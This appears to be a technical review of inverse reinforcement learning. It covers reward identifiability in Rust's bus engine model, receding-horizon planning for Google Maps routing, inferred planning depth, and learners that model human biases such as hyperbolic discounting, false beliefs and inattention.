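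Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) estimate the long-run totals directly from observed transitions, with a form of regression used in reinforcement learning to evaluate policies. The learner therefore doesn't have to model how states change, which may be difficult if a state is, say, the text of a chapter that someone has just read. Rawat and Rust note that the method is less precise than maximum likelihood when the form of the transition probabilities is known.

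The regression also needs suitable features for approximating the totals. In Rawat's simulation with 8,000 states, a simple linear version took 0.1 seconds but consistently underestimated the replacement cost. A neural-network version largely removed this bias and was about as accurate as the nested algorithm, but it took 36 seconds, compared with 4.4 for the nested algorithm. The neural network would therefore be worth using only in larger problems or ones where exact planning is impossible.

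### The same model in machine learning

Computer scientists derived the soft Bellman equation differently. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 and extended in 2010, finds a policy that produces the same average feature totals as the person's behaviour, rather than starting from hidden shocks. For Zurcher, the policy would have to replace as many engines as he did and run them at the same mileages, on average, with future months discounted. Many policies can do this, so the method selects the most random one, the one with the highest entropy, to avoid adding patterns that the data don't require.

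Solving this problem introduces one multiplier for each feature total that has to match. The solution is a softmax policy whose values satisfy the soft Bellman equation, and the multipliers are the reward weights. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a weight is

$$\text{observed total of the feature} - \text{total expected under the trial reward}$$

If the trial reward leads to too few replacements, for instance, the learner lowers the replacement cost. The standard algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation by working backwards, computes the expected totals by working forwards, and then adjusts the weights. Like Rust's algorithm, it has to plan again after every adjustment.

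In the economists' model, the manager always takes the best action given his shocks, while the machine-learning version treats the policy itself as random. The two give identical choice probabilities, so observed choices can't show which interpretation is right. A third version, used in the original Bayesian form of IRL, makes different predictions because it applies softmax to values computed as if the person would never make a random choice again.

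In the example with new and old engines, this version predicts that the manager replaces old engines in 54% of months instead of 37%. A manager who expects future shocks has more reason to wait, because next month may be a more convenient time. Fitting the two models to the same records would therefore give different cost estimates.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Even if the learner knew exactly how often Zurcher replaces engines at every mileage, how mileage changes, and that he plans as the model assumes, it couldn't determine his reward without further assumptions. With 90 states and two actions, an unrestricted reward has 180 numbers, while his behaviour provides only 90 probabilities.

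Rawat and Rust give a formula for the other rewards that fit. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and define

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

Subtracting $h(s)$ affects both actions equally, so it doesn't change the choice between them. The middle term rewards actions that lead to states with a high $h$, but the manager loses the same amount when he reaches them, so his behaviour stays the same.

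In the example with two kinds of engine, setting $h$ to 0 for new engines and −10 for old ones turns a manager who dislikes running old engines into one who enjoys replacing them:

| | Dislikes old engines | Enjoys replacing old engines |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for keeping a new engine | 0 | −1.8 |
| Reward for replacing a new engine | −3 | −4.8 |
| Reward for keeping an old engine | −1 | 0 |
| Reward for replacing an old engine | −3 | 5.2 |
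| Old engines replaced each month, if 20% of new ones age | 37% | 37% |
| Old engines replaced each month, if 5% of new ones age | 51% | 0.6% |

No amount of data from the original environment can distinguish these managers. If the company buys engines that age more slowly, one manager replaces old engines more often because the benefit lasts longer, while the other almost stops replacing them because he would have to put up with a new engine for much longer before he could enjoy replacing it.

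*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that one policy is better than another by the same amount under all these rewards, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. A learner can therefore use any of them to improve maintenance of the existing engines. But it needs the right one to predict what Zurcher would do with different engines, or to explain what he wants.

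Economists usually resolve this by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. Rust assumed that a replacement costs the same at any mileage, which rules out the manager in the right-hand column. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people who read serialised fiction and assumed that giving up on a story has a reward of zero. *Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that, given such an assumption, the learner can estimate the policy, solve one linear equation for long-run values, and then calculate the reward. But if the assumption is wrong, the estimated reward will be wrong too, even though it fits the behaviour perfectly.

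Rust's study provides a real example of two models that give similar predictions within the observed data but different ones outside it. He used a forward-looking model and a short-sighted model to compute how many engines Zurcher would replace at different parts prices. Both models predict the same number at the actual price of $4,343. The short-sighted model predicts more replacements than the forward-looking one at lower prices and fewer at higher prices. Prices had hardly varied, so Rust could not tell from the records which model was right.

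Rust also showed Zurcher several curves for how the chance of replacement rises with mileage and asked which best described his decisions. Zurcher chose curves that level off at 7% or 8% a month after 350,000 miles. The forward-looking model produces such a curve, while the short-sighted model's curve climbs above 20% by 450,000 miles. Zurcher's answer helped to choose between the models, which his recorded decisions could not do because few buses in the data had gone that far.

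Predictions about new environments have sometimes held up in direct tests. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Todd and Wolpin, who fitted a model of this kind to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would respond. This is better evidence than a close fit to past choices, because even a wrong model can fit those perfectly. Zurcher had over 20 years of experience with a repetitive decision, and he may have planned more like the model than most people, who often look only a few steps ahead.

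## Limited planning depth: route choice in Google Maps

Modelling someone who looks only a few steps ahead takes less computation, so planning depth is a good test of Lindner and El-Assady's prediction that realism makes learning harder. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) compared planning depths on the very large problem of learning people's route preferences from their trips. Limiting the depth made training much faster, and the routes were at least as good.

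### A planning problem for every destination

The states are about 200 million road segments, and the actions are the turns between them. Barnes and colleagues used two weeks of trips by people using Google Maps navigation. They trained on 110 million trips and evaluated on 10 million. The average car trip covered 9.7 km and about 100 segments.

Each segment has a reward of zero or less, which acts as a penalty that the driver accepts in order to arrive. The simplest version of the reward is a weighted sum of features such as travel time, distance and road surface. The largest version adds a separate parameter for every link in the network, about 360 million in total. These parameters can correct for errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the data marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed. The learner raised the road's reward enough to cancel the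 mistake.

Rust's algorithm solved one planning problem for each trial reward. Route choice requires a separate one for each destination, because the value of a turn depends on where the driver is going. The learner also changes the reward after every few trips, so it has to solve these problems repeatedly.

Some of the savings came from changes unrelated to the choice model. Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each in parallel. They also merged road segments with only one exit with the segments that followed, and split junctions with many exits into simpler ones. The merging and splitting made training 2.7 times faster and barely changed accuracy.

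### Receding-horizon inverse planning

In route choice, maximum-entropy IRL applies softmax at every junction. Its values spread back from the destination by one segment per sweep, so a trip of 100 segments needs at least 100 sweeps.

Receding-horizon inverse planning (RHIP) applies softmax only to the next $H$ steps. After that, it assumes that the driver takes the best route. For each trip and trial reward, it works as follows:

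1. Find the best route from every segment to the destination with Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast shortest-path search. Let $V_0(s)$ be the total reward of the best route from segment $s$.
2. Apply the soft Bellman equation $H$ times, starting from these values. If turn $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, each round computes $V_h(s) = \log \sum_a \exp\big(r(s,a) + V_{h-1}(s')\big)$.
3. Set the probability of each turn to the softmax of $r(s,a) + V_{H-1}(s')$.
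4. From each point on the real trip, follow these probabilities for $H$ steps and then the best route to the destination. This gives the expected use of every segment.
5. Repeat the forecast with the driver's actual next turn in place of the predicted one. Raise the reward of segments that appear more often in this second forecast, and lower the reward of those that appear less often.

Suppose a driver can turn left onto a single route or right towards a fork with two routes, and all three routes have the same total reward. With $H = 1$, the model compares only the best route on each side, so it predicts that half of drivers turn right. Maximum-entropy IRL counts all three routes and predicts two-thirds. With $H = 10$, the model predicts two-thirds if the fork is at the next junction, but one half if it is 20 segments away. A driver may well not think about a fork that far ahead.

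The model has to include the best route beyond the horizon. Barnes and colleagues mention an earlier method that also limited planning depth but assumed zero reward past that point. Under that assumption, a driver who is 100 segments from home and looks 10 segments ahead would have no reason to drive towards home.

RHIP includes three older methods as special cases. With $H = 0$ it becomes maximum margin planning, which assumes the driver takes the best route (with a margin term added to the reward). With $H = 1$ it becomes the original Bayesian IRL, which assumes the driver makes every later turn perfectly. With $H = \infty$ it gives the same policy as maximum-entropy IRL.

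### Routes that never arrive

A finite depth also avoids a numerical problem. Maximum-entropy IRL adds up the weights of routes of every length, including those that circle the same block many times. Suppose every segment leads to three others and has reward $-c$. There are $3^n$ routes of $n$ segments, each with weight $e^{-cn}$, so their total weight is $(3e^{-c})^n$. If $c$ is below $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, longer routes have more total weight than shorter ones, and the model predicts that the driver will never arrive.

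Barnes and colleagues proved a general version of this condition and saw large spikes in the training loss when rewards approached zero. They managed the problem by choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules carefully. RHIP avoids this problem for any finite $H$ because the driver always follows the best route eventually.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the log-likelihood is concave in maximum-entropy IRL but may not be in RHIP with $H = 1$ or $H = 10$, because the value of the best route is a maximum over many routes. But the most accurate rewards in the study included a neural network, so concavity was not guaranteed under either model.

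### Faster training and slightly better routes

With $H = 10$, RHIP trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL and produced the most accurate routes. Starting maximum-entropy IRL from the shortest-path values, without limiting planning depth, made it only 16% faster. Most of the speedup therefore came from changing the choice model.

Barnes and colleagues compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Orlando. They counted a route as correct only if it matched the person's trip exactly. These are the results with the neural network and the separate parameters for each link:

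| Method | Softmax steps | Car trips matched | Two-wheeler trips matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 0 | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Bayesian IRL | 1 | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| RHIP | best of 2, 10 and 100 | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | unlimited | 50.1% | 54.9% |

RHIP's lead over the next-best method was 0.23 percentage points for cars (p = 0.051) and 0.18 for two-wheelers (p = 0.122). Barnes and colleagues call both gains significant, but their results table uses an unusual threshold of p below 0.122, and neither gain passes the usual 5% threshold. They argue that the p-values are conservative because all the methods were tested on the same trips. They also measured how much of each route overlapped with the real one, and RHIP had no significant advantage on that measure. The evidence is therefore strong that limiting the depth saved time without reducing accuracy, but weak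 that it improved accuracy.

The form of the reward affected accuracy far more than the choice of planner did. Replacing the simple weighted sum with the most flexible reward raised RHIP's accuracy on car trips from 45.5% to 50.3%. That gain of 4.8 percentage points is about 20 times RHIP's lead over maximum-entropy IRL.

The final worldwide model for cars took 1.4 GPU-years to train, or about five days on 100 graphics processors. It matched 49.6% of trips, compared with 42.8% for a method that combined predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Using the model takes little computation because Google can store the learned rewards and answer each request with an ordinary route search.

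### Do drivers plan this way?

Barnes and colleagues suggest that $H = 10$ did best because people consider many routes nearby and use approximations further away. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it.

All the trips came from people who had navigation switched on, so many of them were probably following the app's suggestions. Because the app searches for the best route, their trips could make shortest-path planning look like a good model of drivers. Maximum-entropy IRL also had trouble converging, which might explain its slightly lower accuracy, so it may describe drivers just as well.

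Barnes and colleagues used each planner to learn a reward, then found the best route under that reward with an ordinary search, so the accuracy figures don't test the planner directly either. The likelihood is a more direct test because it uses the predicted probability of each choice. For car trips, the average negative log-likelihood was nearly the same for RHIP (2.881) and maximum-entropy IRL (2.889).

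RHIP also assumes more human ability than its name suggests. It limits how many alternatives the driver considers, but it still assumes that, beyond the tenth step, the driver knows the best route across the rest of the city.

Assuming a short planning horizon can work better even when the person plans further ahead. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) attributes this to less overfitting. With little data, a learner that allows for long-range plans can find an elaborate explanation that fits the observed decisions but fails on other decisions.

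They represent a shorter horizon by a discount factor $\hat\gamma$ below the person's true one, $\gamma$. The loss is the value that the learned policy gives up compared with the person's own policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{2\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max}$$

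Here $N$ is the number of observed decisions, $|S|$ is the number of states, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at that horizon. The first term covers errors in the reward, and the second covers the harm from planning over too short a horizon. Shortening the horizon reduces the first term and increases the second.

If the true discount factor is 0.99, using 0.9 instead makes the first term's leading fraction 100 times smaller. But it also raises the second term from zero to $90R_{\max}$, close to the largest possible loss of $100R_{\max}$. The formula is therefore too loose for choosing a horizon in practice. Xu and colleagues instead fit the reward with several horizons and keep the one that best predicts held-out decisions. Their results with this method supported their theory in four tasks.

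The explanation also requires some limit on the possible rewards. If every action in every state can have any reward, even a person who ignores the future could follow any policy, so assuming a short planning horizon would not rule any out.

It is unclear how much of this applies to Google Maps. The data were plentiful overall, though some of the 360 million links probably had few trips. RHIP also keeps distant rewards at full weight, unlike a planner with a lower discount factor. Still, the theorem shows that a short horizon can perform better for statistical reasons, so its success alone does not show that people plan that way.

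### Inferring depth from a single planning run

RHIP uses the same planning depth for everyone. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) infers each person's depth from their behaviour. In its motivating example, someone in a maze walks to an orange star when the route is easy to work out, but settles for a blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to work out, even though the orange star is equally far away in both cases. A person who can search only a few moves ahead would behave this way. Softmax can't explain the difference, because its probabilities depend on the value of each option and not on how hard that value is to discover.

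If the depth $d$ is unknown, the learner has to average over the possibilities:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{d} p_i(d)\; P(a \mid s, r, d)$$

Here $p_i(d)$ is the probability that person or group $i$ searches to depth $d$. The learner estimates these probabilities together with the reward. One way to do this is to run the planner separately for each depth. If each extra level takes one unit of work, the runs for depths 1 to 20 take $1 + 2 + \dots + 20 = 210$ units.

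Jacob and colleagues avoid this with anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and still give a usable answer. A search to depth 20 passes through depths 1 to 19, so the learner can record the predicted action probabilities for all 20 depths in one run of 20 units. The more general model therefore needs hardly more planning than one with the depth fixed at 20.

The first test of the method used simulated people who walked through mazes with search depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The method recovered the depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the next moves, compared with 20% for softmax and 16% for a model with the depth fixed at 20. But the simulated people followed the method's assumptions, so the test shows only that the method works when those assumptions are right.

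The results with real people were much closer. In a game from an earlier study, a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener tries to pick it out. Depth here means how many rounds of reasoning a player does about the other player. When Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill, their model identified the speaker's colour 84.0% of the time and a softmax version 83.9%. When they grouped the games by difficulty, their model did slightly worse than the softmax version (82.7% against 83.5%).

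In chess, depth is the number of positions a player's search examines. The model predicted 44.17% of moves, while the best existing approach, which adjusts how far players depart from their first instinct, predicted 43.77%. The gap is about 48 moves in a test set of 12,040.

The model inferred deeper search for stronger chess players, for players who faced stronger opponents, and for games with more time per move. It was given the group each game belonged to, but not which groups should search further. This is better evidence that the inferred depth reflects real planning than a small gain in accuracy would be, because there is no obvious reason why a parameter that only reduced overfitting would increase with time per move.

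Chess also makes planning depth easier to identify, since everyone wants to win. Jacob and colleagues trained a single measure of how good each position is on about 6 million moves, then held it fixed while estimating planning depths. When people want different things, a learner may not be able to tell whether someone passed up a distant reward because they didn't see it or didn't want it.

### Depth that changes with the situation

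The same person may plan far ahead on an empty road but only a step or two ahead when a car is approaching. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim and colleagues introduce SC-AIRL (State-Conditional Adversarial IRL), which estimates a different mix of planning depths for each situation. It trains a separate model for each participant in two stages.

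The first stage learns one reward and several planners. Each planner is a neural network that adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps and estimates later rewards with a learned value function. A classifier learns to distinguish the participant's actions from the planners', and the reward comes from its scores. The planners learn by trial and error to earn more of this reward, which makes their behaviour harder to distinguish from the participant's.

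The second stage freezes the reward and the planners. It then trains another network, the router, to predict from the situation how much weight to give each planner. The router learns by maximising the likelihood of the participant's actions.

Kim and colleagues used data from two simulated tasks. In one, 52 people crossed roads on foot within 30 seconds, and the planners looked 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway, and the planners looked 2.4 to 4.8 seconds ahead. The table gives the share of actions that each version predicted correctly in episodes it had not seen:

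| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL, unlimited depth | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths chosen once per episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths chosen in each situation (SC-AIRL) | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

In the crossing task, a single fixed depth accounted for more than half of the improvement over the standard method. On the highway, much of the gain came from averaging several planners. In one training run, weighting the planners equally in every situation gave 68.8%, compared with 62.4% for the standard method and 72.0% for SC-AIRL. Choosing the depth by situation added only about a third of the total gain in that run.

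Direct imitation predicted actions best in both tasks. On the highway, participants left the controls alone in 79.4% of the test steps, so a rule that always predicted this would also have beaten SC-AIRL. The comparison with standard adversarial IRL shows that limited planning depth helps this kind of learner, but its accuracy is still modest.

SC-AIRL can't use the shortcut that reduces the computation needed for latent inference budgets, because a network trained to look 5 steps ahead isn't an intermediate result of training one to look 10 steps ahead. Each depth therefore needs its own training. With four depths, a round of training took 4.0 to 4.4 times as much processor time as with the standard method. In the crossing task, training took up to 75 hours per participant. Running the planners on separate processor cores removes most of the extra waiting time but none of the extra computation.

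Training the router in a separate second stage seems to be worthwhile. When Kim and colleagues instead trained it together with the reward and the planners, accuracy on the training data fell from 76.8% to 72.6%. They suggest that changes in the router disturb the signal the planners learn from.

The inferred depth is harder to interpret than in chess. If the planners' value functions were exact, every planner would learn from the same signal on average, regardless of depth. The inferred depth therefore partly measures how much each planner relies on an imperfect estimate. The inferred depth also depends on the designer's choices. With depths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 instead of the original four, participants' average inferred depths correlated at only 0.69 with the original ones. On the highway, the measured change in depth near other cars did not reproduce well across training runs.

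SC-AIRL made better predictions than the standard method, but the two inferred fairly similar rewards. In the crossing task, their rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75, compared with about 0.80 between two runs of SC-AIRL. Changing the planner therefore altered the inferred reward only slightly more than repeating the training did. Kim and colleagues don't claim that either reward is what the participants valued, and the experiment had no independent measure of that.

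## Biased planners: procrastination, temptation and false beliefs

A driver who considers only the next ten turns still wants the same thing at every junction, but other people change their minds on the way. For example, someone might set out for a vegetarian café, pass a doughnut shop, go in and regret it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a learner that infers such changes of mind and false beliefs together with the reward.

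Errors that always go the same way can mislead a learner that treats all mistakes as random noise. If a man smokes every day but wishes he could quit, such a learner may predict his smoking very well and still infer that he values it.

### Preferences that reverse

Models of planning usually discount exponentially, so a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full value. Hyperbolic discounting instead divides the full value by $1+kt$, where $k$ is the strength of the discounting. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), extensive behavioural research suggests that the hyperbolic form describes people better.

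Suppose $k = 1$, a doughnut is worth 6 and lunch at the café is worth 10. The doughnut shop is four steps away and the café six:

| | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 6/5 = 1.20 | 10/7 = 1.43 |
| Value four steps later | 6/1 = 6 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

A person sets out for the café, but at the door of the doughnut shop she prefers the doughnut. Exponential discounting rules out this reversal, because walking four steps multiplies both values by the same factor. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that every other kind of discounting allows such reversals.

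Suppose a learner that assumes softmax without discounting watches her at the door of the shop. With the rationality parameter at 1, she goes in 94% of the time. The learner infers that a doughnut is worth 2.67 more to her than lunch at the café, when it is actually worth 4 less, and watching more visits makes the learner more confident in this wrong answer.

Letting the learner fit an exponential discount factor doesn't help. If the rewards are 6 and 10, choosing the doughnut at the door requires $\gamma^2$ to be below 0.6, but setting out for the café requires $\gamma^2$ to be above 0.6, so the learner has to treat one of the choices as a mistake.

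### Naive and sophisticated planners

Her choice also depends on what she expects to do later. A naive planner assumes that her later self will weigh the options as she does now, so she takes the direct route to the café and expects to walk past the shop.

A sophisticated planner knows that she will give in at the door, so she expects the direct route to end with a doughnut, which is worth 1.20 at the start. If a detour that avoids the shop reaches the café in seven steps, lunch is worth 10/8 = 1.25, so she takes the detour. If the detour takes eight steps, lunch is worth only 1.11, and she goes straight for the doughnut.

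Evans and colleagues describe both planners with one recursion. Let $Q_d(s,a)$ be the present value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ after a delay of $d$ steps:

$$Q_d(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1+kd} + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_{d+1}(s',a')$$

Here $\pi$ is what the person expects to do in the next state. The naive planner expects to follow a softmax of $Q_{d+1}$, while the sophisticated planner expects to follow a softmax of $Q_0$. When they reach that state, both follow a softmax of $Q_0$, so only the sophisticated planner predicts her own choices correctly.

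A person with false beliefs plans the same way, but averages over the worlds she considers possible. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule as she goes. If she wrongly thinks a noodle shop is open, she walks towards it until she sees that it is closed.

### What each bias adds to the computation

On a grid of 100 squares, a planner with consistent preferences needs 100 values for each action. With hyperbolic discounting, the value also depends on the delay, so a planner needs 2,000 values for each action to cover trips of up to 20 steps.

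Including a person's beliefs in the state makes the state larger. Suppose there are four restaurants, and the person can only find out whether each is open by seeing it. Each restaurant is then unseen, seen open or seen closed, which gives 81 combinations and a table of 162,000 values for each action. If what she saw were inconclusive evidence, her belief could be any probability, and the designer would have to approximate the table.

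Sophisticated planning also needs a rule for ties. Skalse and Abate show that a sophisticated person can have several valid plans with different values, because today's best choice may depend on which of two equally good actions she takes tomorrow. The softmax rule used by Evans and colleagues removes the ambiguity by giving equally good actions the same probability.

The learner then has to search over possible people. Evans and colleagues define a person by rewards, beliefs, the strength of discounting, the rationality parameter and a type (consistent, naive or sophisticated). They restrict each continuous unknown to a grid of values and compute the exact posterior over all combinations. With ten values for each of five unknowns, the planner has to run 100,000 times, which takes nearly three hours at a tenth of a second per run.

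Their model gives each restaurant an immediate reward and a delayed one, so a doughnut can be tempting now and disappointing later. With three kinds of restaurant, the model has nine unknowns: six rewards, one belief, the discounting strength and the rationality parameter. A full grid would require a billion runs and take more than three years.

Evans and colleagues wrote the planner as a short program in WebPPL, a language that automates Bayesian inference. Adding another bias may mean changing only a few lines, which saves programming time but doesn't make the program run faster.

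### Inferring preferences from a walk to lunch

In Evans and colleagues' first example, Alice walks towards the vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the same chain is slightly closer to where she started. She would have gone to that branch if she had wanted a doughnut all along, and she would have carried on if she had wanted the café. The learner concludes that she is either very erratic or naive.

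If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the doughnut, but not too much more. With the earlier distances and a doughnut worth 6, she sets out for the café only if its reward is above 8.4, and gives in at the door only if that reward is below 18. These limits depend on how strongly she discounts. With $k = 0.5$ they are 8 and 12, and with $k = 2$ they are about 8.7 and 30. We therefore can't tell from one walk whether she has a mild preference and mild temptation or a strong preference and strong temptation.

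Beth avoids the doughnut shop by taking a longer route to the café. She may be a sophisticated planner, but the longer route also passes a noodle shop that is closed. If she was sure it was open, her walk is most likely when she likes noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, her taste for noodles doesn't affect how likely the walk is, so we can't infer that taste from it.

In the last example, one person takes three walks, ending at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once, by Beth's route. A learner that assumes consistent preferences infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the trip to the café as noise. Evans and colleagues' learner assigns a 59% probability to the person preferring the café, because taking a detour to avoid temptation is evidence of wanting to reach the café.

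### Comparison with human judges

Evans and colleagues compared their learner with human judges because the true preferences of a character in a diagram are unknown. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two walks that suggested a preference for the café, then either Alice's or Beth's walk. They rated four explanations for that last walk from 1 to 3. The top-rated explanation for Alice's walk was that she gave in to temptation, and for Beth's that she avoided it.

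The second experiment left out the earlier walks and didn't say whether the walker knew which restaurants were open. The judges wrote their own explanations, 31 people for Alice and 40 for Beth. False beliefs and plain preferences were now more common explanations than temptation. The learner also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains these walks only for a narrow range of rewards. Few people gave an explanation that the model could not express.

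In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% inferred a preference for the café, close to the learner's 59%. Evans and colleagues report a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, which gives a range that includes an even split. If each person gave one answer, the usual margin would be wider, at about 14 points. The result suggests that people don't simply count choices, since the walker chose the doughnut shop on two of the three walks, but it is only weak evidence that most people attribute those choices to temptation.

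Agreement with human judges also does not guarantee accuracy, because people may share a mistaken theory of why others eat doughnuts. Evans and colleagues themselves call for other standards. A stronger test would use real choices by people whose preferences the researchers had measured by another method.

### Comparisons by people with false beliefs

False beliefs also affect how people compare short clips of a robot, because their choice may depend on what they think will happen after each clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot that has to reach a treasure on a grid. A person who wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right will prefer a clip in which it moves left, away from the treasure. A learner that assumes the person knows the real grid will conclude that the left edge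 is rewarding.

Marklund and Van Roy score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward collected during the clip plus the person's own estimate of what will follow:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The learner fits $r$ and $V$ together with the Bradley–Terry model. The false belief raises $V$ at the left edge but does not change $r$. The learner can separate the two because $r$ counts at every step of a clip and $V$ counts only at the end. Marklund and Van Roy assume that some reward expresses the person's preferences between complete futures, and that the person compares clips by the futures that seem likely to follow. Under these two axioms, they prove that any $r$ and $V$ that reproduce all the preferences between clips contain a reward that ranks complete futures correctly.

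This avoids the computation that Evans and colleagues' approach needs, because the learner never has to run a planner or identify the false belief. But it has to estimate an extra number for each state. In a test on a 5 × 5 grid, two simulated people wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one of them believed that the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same reward from both, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since only one of the 25 squares had a reward, guessing zero everywhere would give an error of 0.2.

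Learning was much slower when the estimates of the future were large compared with the rewards. Comparing clips that end in the same state sped up learning, most of all when the estimates were large, because $V$ then cancels, much as the normaliser cancels in DPO. However, the model counts every reward within a clip at full weight, so it handles false beliefs but not temptation.

### Biased attention

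People also make mistakes because they overlook things. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans with a simplified picture of the road that includes only some of the objects on it. The driver tends to choose a picture that leads to good driving and contains few objects, but also has biases, such as a habit of ignoring ice. If $\lambda$ lists the strengths of these biases and $C$ is a simplified picture, the likelihood of a trip is

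$$P(\text{trip} \mid \lambda) = \sum_{C} P(C \mid \lambda)\; P(\text{trip} \mid C)$$

With 15 other vehicles, there are $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ possible pictures. In their realistic driving simulator, Banerjee and colleagues allowed only pictures with a single vehicle, which leaves 15. To avoid solving a planning problem for each picture, they hid the ignored vehicles from a pretrained driving policy that comes with the simulator and observed what it did.

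The biases affect which picture the driver chooses, but not how the driver plans once the picture is fixed, so the learner can do all the planning before searching for $\lambda$. Simulating 166 pictures from ten traffic scenes took an hour on one graphics processor. Estimating three biases from 80 nine-second trips then took about three and a half minutes on a laptop. This shortcut requires a known reward, because a learner that also had to infer what the driver wanted would need new plans for each reward it tried.

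The tests used simulated drivers with known biases. For 215 drivers in the realistic simulator, the estimates were close to the true values, and about 12 minutes of driving from each driver was enough. In a simpler grid world with 1,000 simulated drivers, the learner recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but was less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers pay attention to parked cars whatever their bias, so it is hard to infer the bias from their behaviour.

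Banerjee and colleagues also fitted standard IRL to 100 trips by a driver who tends to ignore ice. They gave it the true reward and let it add bonuses for driving on ice, random errors and a different discount factor. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often. The fitted driver mostly avoided the second patch, drove more erratically and sometimes missed the goal. But they chose this scene to show that such a failure is possible, and a reward with more adjustable parts might have fitted better. They have not yet tested the method on human drivers.

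### Different wants behind the same behaviour

Even with an exact model of how someone discounts and plans, a learner may be unable to infer what they want. Skalse and Abate illustrate hyperbolic discounting with a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefits have a reward of 30. With $k = 1$, joining and then exercising is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, so a naive person joins. Once she is a member, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so she goes home, which is worth 0. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. A third type, which they call resolute, joins and exercises as planned.

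Now compare the naive person with someone who simply likes being a member:

| | Wants to be fit | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Chance of joining | 73% | 73% |
| Chance that a member exercises | 27% | 27% |
| Best plan without discounting | Join and exercise | Join and go home |

The chances, which assume softmax with a rationality parameter of 1, are the same for both people, so the learner could not tell which one it is watching, however many gym visits it observed. Yet an assistant meant to help them follow through on their goals should urge only the first to exercise.

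Skalse and Abate prove that this problem extends to naive, sophisticated and resolute planners in any environment that is certain to end and in which actions can affect at least one later state. Suppose the assistant plans with exponential discounting. Unless its discount factor equals the weight the person gives to the next step relative to the present one, every reward has an alternative that produces exactly the same behaviour in the person but a different best plan for the assistant. With $k = 1$ that weight is one half, so the assistant would have to be extremely impatient to avoid the problem.

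In Rust's study, the rewards that fitted Zurcher's behaviour led to different actions only when the engines were different. With a hyperbolic discounter, the rewards that fit the person's behaviour can lead to different actions even in the original environment, once the learner plans more consistently than the person does.

Further assumptions can resolve the ambiguity. If the learner knows that joining has a reward of −1 and going home has a reward of 0, only the rewards in the first column fit. Evans and colleagues use a similar restriction when they assign rewards to restaurants rather than streets. If Beth could also enjoy the longer street for its own sake, the learner could infer much less about the café from her detour.

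### An incomplete list of biases

These methods correct only the errors that the designer thought to include. *What are biases anyway*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the word "bias" covers such different things that no simple model seems to fit them all. For example, hyperbolic discounting changes the weight of a reward, while inattention leaves objects out of the plan, so code that models one is little help in modeling the other.

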